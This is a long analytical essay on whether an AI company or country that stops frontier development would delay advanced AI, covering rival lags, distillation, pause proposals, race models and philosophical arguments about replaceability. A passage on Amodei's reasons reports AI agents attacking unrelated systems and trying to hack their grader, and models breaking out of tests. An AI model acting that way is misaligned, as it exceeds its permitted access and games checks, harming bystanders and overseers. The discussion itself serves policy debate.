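A rival's current lag shows how soon it could replace the leader only if it would keep up its present speed without the leader. Suppose the rival is *L* months behind and would progress at a fraction *f* of the leader's speed. It would need (*L* + *D*)/*f* months to reach a capability that the leader would have reached in *D* months, so the leader's stopping would delay that capability by (*L* + *D*)/*f* − *D* months. The table below applies this formula to a rival seven months behind, the average lag Epoch found for China.

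| Rival's speed alone, compared with the leader's | Time to match today's best model | Delay to a capability two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 125% | 6 months | 1 month |
| 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 38 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 100 months |

Anyone who says that stopping would gain only seven months assumes that the rival would go as fast alone as the leader does now. If the rival went half as fast, a capability that the leader would have reached in two years would be delayed by more than three years. But the rival could go faster than the leader does now if it gained the leader's customers and staff.

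Imitation is the best-documented way followers depend on leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that distilling American models saves the Chinese company DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted technique and objects to American companies calling it theft. Even if distillation is legitimate, it could still make a follower dependent on the leader.

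From April 2026 the White House and Congress moved against distillation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to coordinate their defences. If Chinese developers relied mainly on copying, their lag should then have grown. In Raschka's figures, Moonshot's lag at release instead fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without easy copying, but it covers only two models from one company, and the defences may not have worked yet.

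Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and leaders are trying to reveal less. In November the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals have not yet discovered everything it knows, but they might not take long to do so.

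Leaders also affect their followers' funding and motives. Investors fund Chinese models partly because American companies have shown that people will buy such products. Fear of falling behind may also lead a government to spend more, as it led Stalin to do after Hiroshima. If American companies stopped, that fear might fade, or Beijing might see a chance to take the lead. The H200 ban suggests that this fear hasn't so far overridden China's other aims.

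But followers have also discovered a good deal for themselves. Kaplan writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. A developer with few chips can benefit from such improvements. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, with about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet V3.2 scored 20 points higher. These figures don't separate what DeepSeek invented from what it read or copied, but they show that it could use efficient methods.

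OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish how it had trained them, but DeepSeek matched them with its R1 model 130 days later. That is very little time to do the work from scratch, so DeepSeek had probably been working on similar ideas already. It may still have gained a great deal from seeing that the approach worked, as Soviet physicists may have from the American hydrogen bomb tests.

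So a Chinese developer working alone would almost certainly keep making progress. The evidence is much too weak to show whether it would move at the leader's present speed or at half that speed. CFR attributes part of the seven-month lead to American chip controls, and thinks closing their loopholes could extend the lead to years.

### If one company stopped

One company stopping is the smallest change to history, because a single board of directors could decide on it. The company's nearest rivals would be two to four months behind, by Epoch's scores from spring 2026, and they would still have each other to learn from and compete with. Most of the company's customers, engineers and chip orders would go to them. There is little reason to expect them to slow down, so the delay would probably be about as long as their lag. If the company was not in the lead, stopping might cause no delay at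 all.

The delay would be longer if the company had unreleased models or secret methods well ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic's redactions leave this possibility open, but outsiders can't tell how large such a lead is. Rivals might also slow down if the company stopped because it had found a danger it could prove to them. Otherwise, there is good evidence for Amodei's claim that others would build AI nearly as fast if a single company stopped.

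### If every American company stopped

Several competing companies would be unlikely to stop at the same time without a government order or a disaster, and either would change other things too. China would also learn of a disaster, and might take it as a warning. A government that ordered the stop would also have to decide what to do about chips. American AI companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. If they stopped buying, chips would be cheaper and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell to China. A historian who imagines this stop can't assume that China's chip shortage would continue.

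If the chip controls held and the American companies also withdrew their models, Chinese developers would have to do more of their own research with fewer chips. They already have models close to the best American ones, so they would probably match today's level within about six to 14 months. It is far less certain when they would build anything much more advanced. The delay could be a few months if they kept up the leaders' present speed, or several years if they worked at only half that speed.

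If the controls collapsed, the delay would probably be nearer the short end of the range, because Chinese developers would have American chips and many of the American companies' former customers.

If the leaders stopped, others could probably still build advanced AI, but it is doubtful that they would build it as soon. Whether they built it at all would also depend on their intentions, in a way that it doesn't when only one company stops. Chinese developers could go on selling useful products for years without anyone in China choosing to pay for the most expensive and dangerous steps towards AGI.

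### If the existing models stayed available

American companies could stop training new models and still sell the ones they have. Rivals could then keep distilling those models, which would help them reach today's frontier but help much less in going beyond it. Suppose this let Chinese developers close the seven-month gap to the frontier at full speed, after which they continued at half speed. They would reach a capability two years beyond today's frontier in 7 + 24/0.5 = 55 months. If the companies also withdrew their existing models, Chinese developers would move at half speed throughout and take 62 months, only seven months longer.

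But people also use AI models to do AI research. If access to the existing models raised the developers' later speed from half to three quarters of the leader's, they would need only 7 + 24/0.75 = 39 months. The delay caused by stopping would fall from 31 months to 15, so leaving powerful models available could undo about half the benefit of the stop.

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Since June 2026 Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. They had reached no decision, and a limit on future releases would not remove existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro from other people's computers. Even if Chinese developers stopped too, anyone with enough chips could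 start from a model about three months behind the best public one.

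## What one company or country could change by stopping

If one AI company stopped, others would almost certainly carry on. Whether it should stop also depends on how dangerous the others' systems would be, how long those systems would take to build and whether any of the others would follow its example. In autumn 2026, AI companies, governments and safety researchers argued about all of this.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

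Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting AI development to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

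Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
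2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it was working with evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data.

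Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how much time such measures would gain. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These are all middle values from wide ranges.

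The gain is smaller still if only one company waits. Suppose its nearest rival is two months behind and doesn't slow down. If waiting sets the company back four months, the technology arrives only two months later than it would have, because the rival builds it first.

### What rivals and governments did next

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an independent outside auditor and a board committee each check that the monitoring works. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

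Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his first one. But an auditor may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access, and none of the accord's controls limits how fast a company advances. Anthropic's example may not have led to the accord. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had their own reasons to sign, since all three had disclosed incidents in which their models got into systems outside a test, and the accord specifically covers such behaviour.

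The United States and China also began to talk about AI. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November, in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The hotline could help them deal with an accident, but neither it nor these statements commit anyone to slowing down.

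In the three months after Amodei's first essay, the clearest responses were about checking and reporting, which a company or country can do without losing much of its lead.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, a writer widely read among people who worry about AI, published *Against SURA* that autumn. SURA is his name for the view that people should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: companies that care about alignment should stop even if the race continues without them, employees who care about it should quit, and a country that cares about it should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China keeps developing it.

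*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. But he thinks a global pause, which he calls Plan A, probably won't happen. He argues that the world would then have to rely on Plan C, and that companies would ruin that plan by stopping now.

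Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises Plan C, in which safety-minded companies first widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superhuman, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. A company that had stopped years earlier would have no lead to use.

Decker (2026), who supports this argument, explains the economic part more clearly in the post *Three Points About AI Safety*. Monitoring and delay are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would then take greater risks. Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

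Plan C depends on one company having a long enough lead. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to end up at less than a month. Epoch AI's scores from the spring put the closest American companies two to four months apart. Both figures are far shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, or the many years of slower progress Lifland thinks it would take to make the risk very small. If the leading American companies paused together, they could use their joint lead over China, but that has averaged only about seven months.

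Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to race, since both would have the good side build dangerous AI first. A rival that also considers itself the good side would conclude that it should build first, and would speed up.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is unlikely and many paths to a good outcome don't involve one. But he doubts that stopping hurts Plan C as much as Alexander thinks. An extreme campaign might hurt it, but a reasonable one could help both plans, because each advance a company makes uses up time, and people who quit loudly alert everyone else. He is unsure how large these effects are, but the second half of SURA clearly matters. Joseph Rotblat had to leave the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why, and the work continued.

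Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that failing to stop dangerous AI would be enormously worse than stopping too much, because a society that stopped would probably start again before long. She compares the worry about stopping too much to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

This is a good answer to people who fear losing AI's benefits for ever, but a weaker one to Alexander, who worries about a stop that leaves a less careful rival in front. In that case, someone else still builds the same technology.

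### Irving's conditional pause

Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on new capabilities too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than defining one for the whole industry, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. Its researchers move to alignment and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

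A rival would gain much less from a temporary pause than from a permanent stop, because the pausing company keeps its staff and goes on selling its existing models. The company still loses time. If it was three months ahead and paused for three months, it would come back roughly level with its nearest rival, assuming the rival had kept going.

Irving and Alexander therefore disagree partly about when to use a lead. Using it now creates a chance that others will join, which could gain much more time than the lead itself. Using it later gives researchers a few weeks or months to work on a more dangerous system, when they would know more about what they had to fix. The shorter the lead, the less there is to save for later, and the better Irving's option of using it now looks.

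Irving doubts that the conditional pause he proposes is always easier to get than an ordinary one. The company has to judge whether its rivals are responding, and it will have only ambiguous evidence, which companies don't tend to act on.

Lifland would have the United States do something similar. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

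### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models how competition affects safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

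For each team, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's abilities and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently, *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its lead is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

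This supports Alexander and Decker, because a larger lead allows more precautions. It is also a reason for diplomacy, since less enmity has the same effect.

The next table applies the model to teams whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, with *e* equal to 1. If the maximum is 1, a team can make up for any lack of ability by cutting corners. If it is 4, ability matters more.

| Teams | Maximum ability | Risk if no team knows any ability, even its own | Risk if every team knows every ability |
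|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best two. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a related model and gives another reason, which is that a larger group is more likely to include a team that wins by ignoring safety. If each team independently had a 10 percent chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 percent with two teams and 65 percent with ten.

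A team has more reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind than if it knows nothing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when teams know only their own ability, the weaker ones take greater risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly linked falling behind to unsafe choices.

Secrecy has dangers too. In *To regulate or not*, unsafe development becomes rare once others are likely enough to find out about it. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A team hurries when it learns how close a rival is, but takes more care when it knows that rivals can see its safety practices. Amodei's evaluators would therefore do the most good if they could report on a company's precautions without revealing how capable its next model will be.

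In the model, if the best of five teams stops, the second-best becomes the leader, and with evenly spread abilities its lead over the third is on average as large as the old leader's was. When every team knows every ability, the average risk doesn't change. But if the better of two teams stops, the other has nobody left to race, so it can take every precaution. One American AI company is much more like the best of five teams than the better of two.

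The model assumes that teams choose once and that the first system decides everything. A leader can't stop and later restart, or persuade anyone to follow its example, so the model leaves out what Irving hopes a pause would achieve.

### When stopping lowers the risk

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the leader's system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a follower's carries 15 percent, and the first system built determines the overall risk. If the leader builds, the risk is 10 percent. If the leader stops and a follower builds with probability *q*, the risk is 15*q* percent, so stopping lowers the risk whenever *q* is below two thirds.

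The threshold moves when the assumptions change. In the table, 1 point of harm is as bad as a 1 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Assumption | Stopping lowers the total harm if the chance that a follower would build is below |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 67% |
| The delay gives people time to reduce the follower's risk to 12% | 83% |
| There is a 30% chance that the follower stops in response | 95% |
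| The follower's lead does 5 points of further harm, for example by strengthening an autocracy | 50% |
| The follower takes more risks once it is in front, which raises its risk to 25% | 40% |
| If nobody builds, people lose benefits worth 2 points | 62% |
| The delay, the possible response and the harm from the follower's lead together | 84% |

The third and last rows give the chance that the follower would build if the leader's stop did not influence it.

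If a single company stops, the chance that someone else builds the system is close to 100 percent, so in the basic case stopping would raise the risk from 10 to 15 percent. Stopping would lower the risk only if there were a more than one in three chance that all its rivals stopped too, or if the delay were long enough to make the follower's system as safe as its own. A delay of two to four months probably isn't long enough, so the case for one company stopping depends almost entirely on whether others respond.

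If the whole United States stopped, it is less certain that someone else would build it, and the delay could last for years. But a rival's lead does more harm when the rival is another country, which brings the threshold back down.

Both sides often overlook two assumptions in the basic case. One is that the leader is safer than the follower. If the follower's risk were also 10 percent, the threshold would be 100 percent, and stopping could not make a catastrophe more likely. CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy, calls its models "obviously" better aligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. That offers some support for a difference in safety, but only between today's models, not the far more powerful ones that might cause a catastrophe.

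The other assumption is that the leader's system would protect the world from later ones. Amodei thinks it could help, since well-built AI would be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If it gave no protection, and the follower built its own system anyway, the world would face both risks, for a total of 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5 percent, compared with 15 percent if the leader had stopped. Without such protection, stopping lowers the risk however likely the follower is to build.

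### Making restraint believable

A 30 percent chance that a rival responds matters a great deal in this calculation, so a leader would want to raise that chance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper isn't about a pause, but a country that pauses also has to make others believe in its intentions.

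A government can easily make promises it doesn't mean, so a credible signal is one that would harm a government that wasn't sincere. One method is for the government to make backing out harmful to itself, for example by making a public promise that would damage its reputation if it broke it. A more drastic method, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to take an action that makes it very difficult or impossible for the government to threaten a rival later.

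AI makes such promises harder to believe for two reasons. First, power can shift. Breaking a promise might hurt the United States a lot today but very little once AI had made it far stronger than everyone else, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained and wait. Second, intentions can change. Even if a rival trusts the current president, another will follow, and people may want more once they have the power to take it.

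Patell and Guest are more hopeful about what would happen under realistic conditions. China can't be sure that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one first, or that it would use it to destroy China's independence. The United States would need only to make China confident enough not to start a war. Similarly, a rival deciding whether to join a pause might need only enough confidence to hold back for a few months and see what happens.

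A pause avoids part of the problem with promises about the future, because the leader gives something up at once. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals would be reluctant to give up its lead, so rivals could learn much more about a government's aims from a long pause than from a short one. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets it back two or three days, which a company could easily accept even if it meant to race. The 14-day waiting period is a better signal, and it grows stronger the longer Anthropic keeps it.

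Whether rivals believe a pause also depends on who announces it. Patell and Guest quote research that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they may not believe one company's pause while the American government talks about winning. Rivals may also doubt a pause they can't check, as Soviet officials did when they assumed that Nixon had merely hidden his biological weapons better. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and they would also help a company prove that it had paused.

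### Signs that rivals are answering a pause

A company that pauses could partly solve Irving's problem of ambiguous evidence by announcing beforehand what it will look for and when it will decide. Some signs should appear much sooner than others:

| What to watch | Rivals are answering | Rivals are carrying on | When it should be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | They publish their own definition of a pause and a starting date | They praise the pause but set no date | 1 month |
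| Evaluators | They let outsiders confirm that large training runs have stopped | They refuse access or allow only a yearly audit | 1 to 3 months |
| Staff | They move researchers to safety and products | They recruit for new training runs | 1 to 3 months |
| Chips | They use them to serve customers and cut back new orders | They add more chips for training | 3 to 6 months |
| The Chinese government | It sends technical experts to discuss how to check a limit | It lifts its restrictions on American chips and directs them to its leading developers | 3 to 6 months |
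| Test scores of new models | They rise more slowly than before | They rise at the old rate or faster | 6 months or more |

Test scores are the easiest of these to measure, but they would reflect a change in a rival's pace only after a delay, because the models it releases in the first few months of a pause would have been trained before the pause began. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rise by about 14 points a year. A rival at full speed would therefore gain 3.5 points in three months and one at half speed would gain 1.75, a difference too small to trust given the margins of error. After six months the gains would be 7 and 3.5 points, which would be easier to tell apart.

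A company three months ahead can't wait six months for test scores without falling behind, so it would have to rely mainly on promises, evaluators and staff. The United States has a longer lead over China, so it could also wait for evidence about chips and negotiations, much of which would have to come from inspectors or intelligence agencies.

A rival that slowed down after the leader paused would not always be doing so in return. It might slow down only because it no longer had a leader to copy, and it would speed up again once the leader resumed. The pause would still have gained some time, but there would be no agreement to extend it. Evaluators could tell the difference if they could see the rival's plans and training runs, but not from scores alone.

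## Whether being replaceable excuses the builder

Even if the replaceability claim is true, and a rival would build an equally dangerous version just as soon if the leader stopped, the leader might still be doing something wrong by building it.

Philosophers test this excuse with an imaginary murder. An assassin shoots a man dead while a second assassin watches from another window, ready to fire if the first loses her nerve. The man would have died either way, but the first assassin still killed him, because her bullet hit him. Causing a death is therefore distinct from making a difference to whether it happens, and Reiss drew the same distinction for historical events.

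Almost everyone would call an assassin a murderer even if a second assassin would otherwise have killed the victim. Anyone who thinks being replaceable excuses a builder has to explain why it doesn't excuse the first assassin.

The case also shows the danger of considering one person at a time. Each assassin can truthfully say that the man would have died even if she had refused, yet he would have lived if both had refused. Two AI companies may be in the same position if each defends building a system by saying that the other would build it anyway.

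### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused it. Glover points out that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so the excuse seems to cover those jobs too.

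Glover still takes the argument seriously because he defends consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. If accepting and refusing the job would have exactly the same results, a consequentialist cannot condemn the scientist who accepts. Glover therefore asks how often the results are the same.

People sometimes say they make no difference when they mean their contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice losing a single bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed nobody. But each has still eaten 100 beans, and the villagers have lost all 10,000. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together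 do noticeable harm, each one does a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

He doesn't apply the principle to elections, because a candidate either wins or loses. A vote that doesn't change the winner contributes nothing to the result, though it may have other effects. Speeding up AI is more like stealing beans. If ten companies each take a month from the time researchers have to make AI safe, each is responsible for the loss of a month. But this doesn't answer a company's claim that a rival would have taken the same month if it hadn't.

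A common reply to that company is to ask what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Glover rejects this reply, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons. If the question describes the scientist's situation fully, it becomes "What if every scientist took the job when an equally good one would otherwise take it?", and again nothing would change. If the question leaves out how other people will behave, acting on the answer can be disastrous. For example, a country facing nuclear-armed enemies might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had disarmed.

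Glover thinks the excuse usually fails because of side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job could do useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have done useful work otherwise. Refusing on principle might make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job to work slowly and hold the project back, he would have to deceive people constantly, and the habit could spread to the rest of his life.

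A refusal can also help start what Glover calls a spiral, in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. For example, people sell a falling currency because others are selling it. Nobody can say in advance how many refusals would start a spiral.

The excuse can still succeed. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support, little chance of finding other work, and no influence on his colleagues. For him, the side effects might favour taking the job. But a refusal by someone as prominent as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal.

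A leading AI company is much more like Russell. Its whole industry would notice if it stopped, and its researchers could work on safety instead. But continuing has side effects too, including the good practices that Amodei hopes other companies will copy. So to complete its defence, a company that has shown it is replaceable must still compare the other effects of stopping and continuing.

Some people would refuse regardless of the results. Glover discusses a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He admires people who live like this, but thinks the principle can lead them to keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which a traveller called Jim finds a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare nineteen if Jim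 shoots one. Glover thinks that if Jim refused in order to protect his own integrity, he would be putting it above nineteen lives.

### The excuse in arms sales

Politicians often use the same excuse for selling weapons to oppressive governments. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because Hong Kong could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* quotes this remark and calls the reasoning the inconsequence argument. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) reports that the Trump administration used the argument in 2019, when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

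The argument is often factually wrong. Christensen notes that an extra seller can push down prices, which lets a government buy more weapons. Without that seller, others might have supplied some of the weapons, but not all of them.

Changing suppliers can also be difficult. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) explains that a buyer may need new spare parts, training and maintenance, and that its new weapons may not work with its old ones. Rifles are easy to replace because factories all over the world make similar ones, but advanced fighter aircraft are not. The brief also points out a contradiction in American policy. Officials say arms sales give the United States influence over buyers, but the United States can't have much influence over a buyer that could easily go elsewhere.

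An AI company's customers can switch much more easily than an air force can, so this reply only slightly weakens a single company's claim to be replaceable. It weakens a country's claim more, because chips and factories are hard to replace.

Other replies would apply even if the buyer could get exactly the same weapons elsewhere. In Williams's case, Jim could save nineteen people by shooting one. The philosopher Victor Tadros changed the case so that the soldier means to kill only one villager, and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager dies either way, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to shoot.

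Christensen distinguishes Jim from most arms sellers. Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, but a seller gets its money even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. The seller foresees the harm but doesn't need it to happen. Similarly, AI companies' plans don't include a catastrophe. That makes them less like the assassin, but it doesn't excuse them, because people can be responsible for dangers they foresee but don't want.

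Christensen also suggests that the seller exploits the victims by treating their danger as an opportunity for profit. Unlike a funeral director, who profits from death by helping the bereaved, an arms seller profits by helping the people who do the harm. Christensen's main reply is that a sale can also harm the victims through what it expresses, and that this harm adds to the total even if one country's tear gas simply replaces another's.

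Even a seller who was replaceable may have had no good reason to think so. Suppose the evidence before a sale suggests that nobody else is offering the weapons, but somebody is. The sale makes no difference, but Christensen thinks the seller still acts wrongly given the evidence. He also criticises an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, even if the evidence would have supported approval.

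The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project out of fear of a German bomb were in the opposite position, because they were wrong but the evidence at first supported them. Anyone who later learned the truth lost that defence. Hinton's later remark that others would soon have done his work doesn't show what he had reason to believe when he did it.

### The lesser evil in the AI dispute

Scott Alexander's argument for careful AI companies goes further than the excuse. The scientist in Glover's essay says that his taking the job makes things no worse, while Alexander thinks a careful company that stays in the race could make the outcome better. Such a company is in effect in the position of Williams's Jim, who can save nineteen people. Alexander's argument therefore depends on two claims, that a rival would build the AI anyway and that the careful company's AI would be safer.

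In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander objects to the view that a company building a potentially dangerous technology must stop even if it expects the race to continue. Mowshowitz replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on. If he is right, doubt about whether a rival would replace them counts against building.

Alexander defended his position with four comparisons, which Pace quotes. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties are full of bad people. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He wants every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't want one country to disarm alone while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

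All four comparisons depend on the contest continuing. Somebody has to win an election, and Russia has already invaded Ukraine, but AI companies might all stop building. Ukraine's weapons are also meant for its enemy, while an AI company could lose control of its own system and endanger everyone, including itself.

Pace offers comparisons in which the supposedly better side creates the same danger as the worse one. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, because a worse country is secretly doing the same.

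These two cases give a government good reason to stop every builder, including those who mean well. But Pace supposes that the government has already defeated the worse side, so the better side no longer has a rival to beat. Alexander considers what to do when nobody can stop the rival.

Pace's third comparison fits that situation better. A new social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and it is still growing. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, planning to make it safe once everyone has joined. The first network is still there, but joining the competitor looks like a bad idea because its founders may never make it safe. This is a fair challenge to Alexander's plan, in which companies build very dangerous AI and make it safe at the last moment. But the strength of the challenge depends on how likely the companies are to succeed, which the comparison can't show.

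Vitalik Buterin answers Alexander with a principle from Alexander's earlier writing, that people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Buterin compares it to the Golden Rule and Immanuel Kant's ethics. Alexander had once praised honest debate as a weapon that works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for both sides. Buterin denies that Alexander's plan favors people who are right, since any rival can also call itself the good side.

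Buterin also predicts that if safety-minded companies all followed the plan, they would race one another, because each could see the others' decisions as dangerous (EconoTimes, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, 2026). This could happen even if they all claimed to be protecting the public (EconoTimes, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, 2026).

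Glover's objection to asking "What if everyone did it?" applies to Buterin's principle, because a company that stops on the grounds that everyone should stop may find that nobody else does. Glover's example of a country that disarms is almost the same as Alexander's nuclear comparison. But the objection doesn't refute Buterin's prediction, because the prediction describes one of Glover's spirals. If one company's racing makes others race, their racing is a real result of its decision.

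How a company states its rule also matters. If only the most careful company built AI, there would be no race, but a company can act only on what it believes, and several may believe they are the most careful. Self-interest makes this more likely because it leads people to accept weak justifications, and, as Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* observes, people mostly use the excuse when they have something to gain from acting or to lose from holding back.

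Buterin could also defend his principle as a matter of fairness, whatever its results. Glover thinks a person who stops helping to push a car is unfair to the others because they have to push harder, but a person who doesn't vote puts no such burden on anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody bears an extra burden. On that view, a company that wants every other company to hold back should hold back too, even if doing so would change nothing.

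### Which arguments depend on history

Some of these arguments depend on how rivals behave, which historians can study, while others would stand even if a replacement were certain.

| Argument | What it needs to be true of rivals | Historical evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Building makes no difference | One would build an equivalent about as soon | How long a second country took, and how much it learned from the first |
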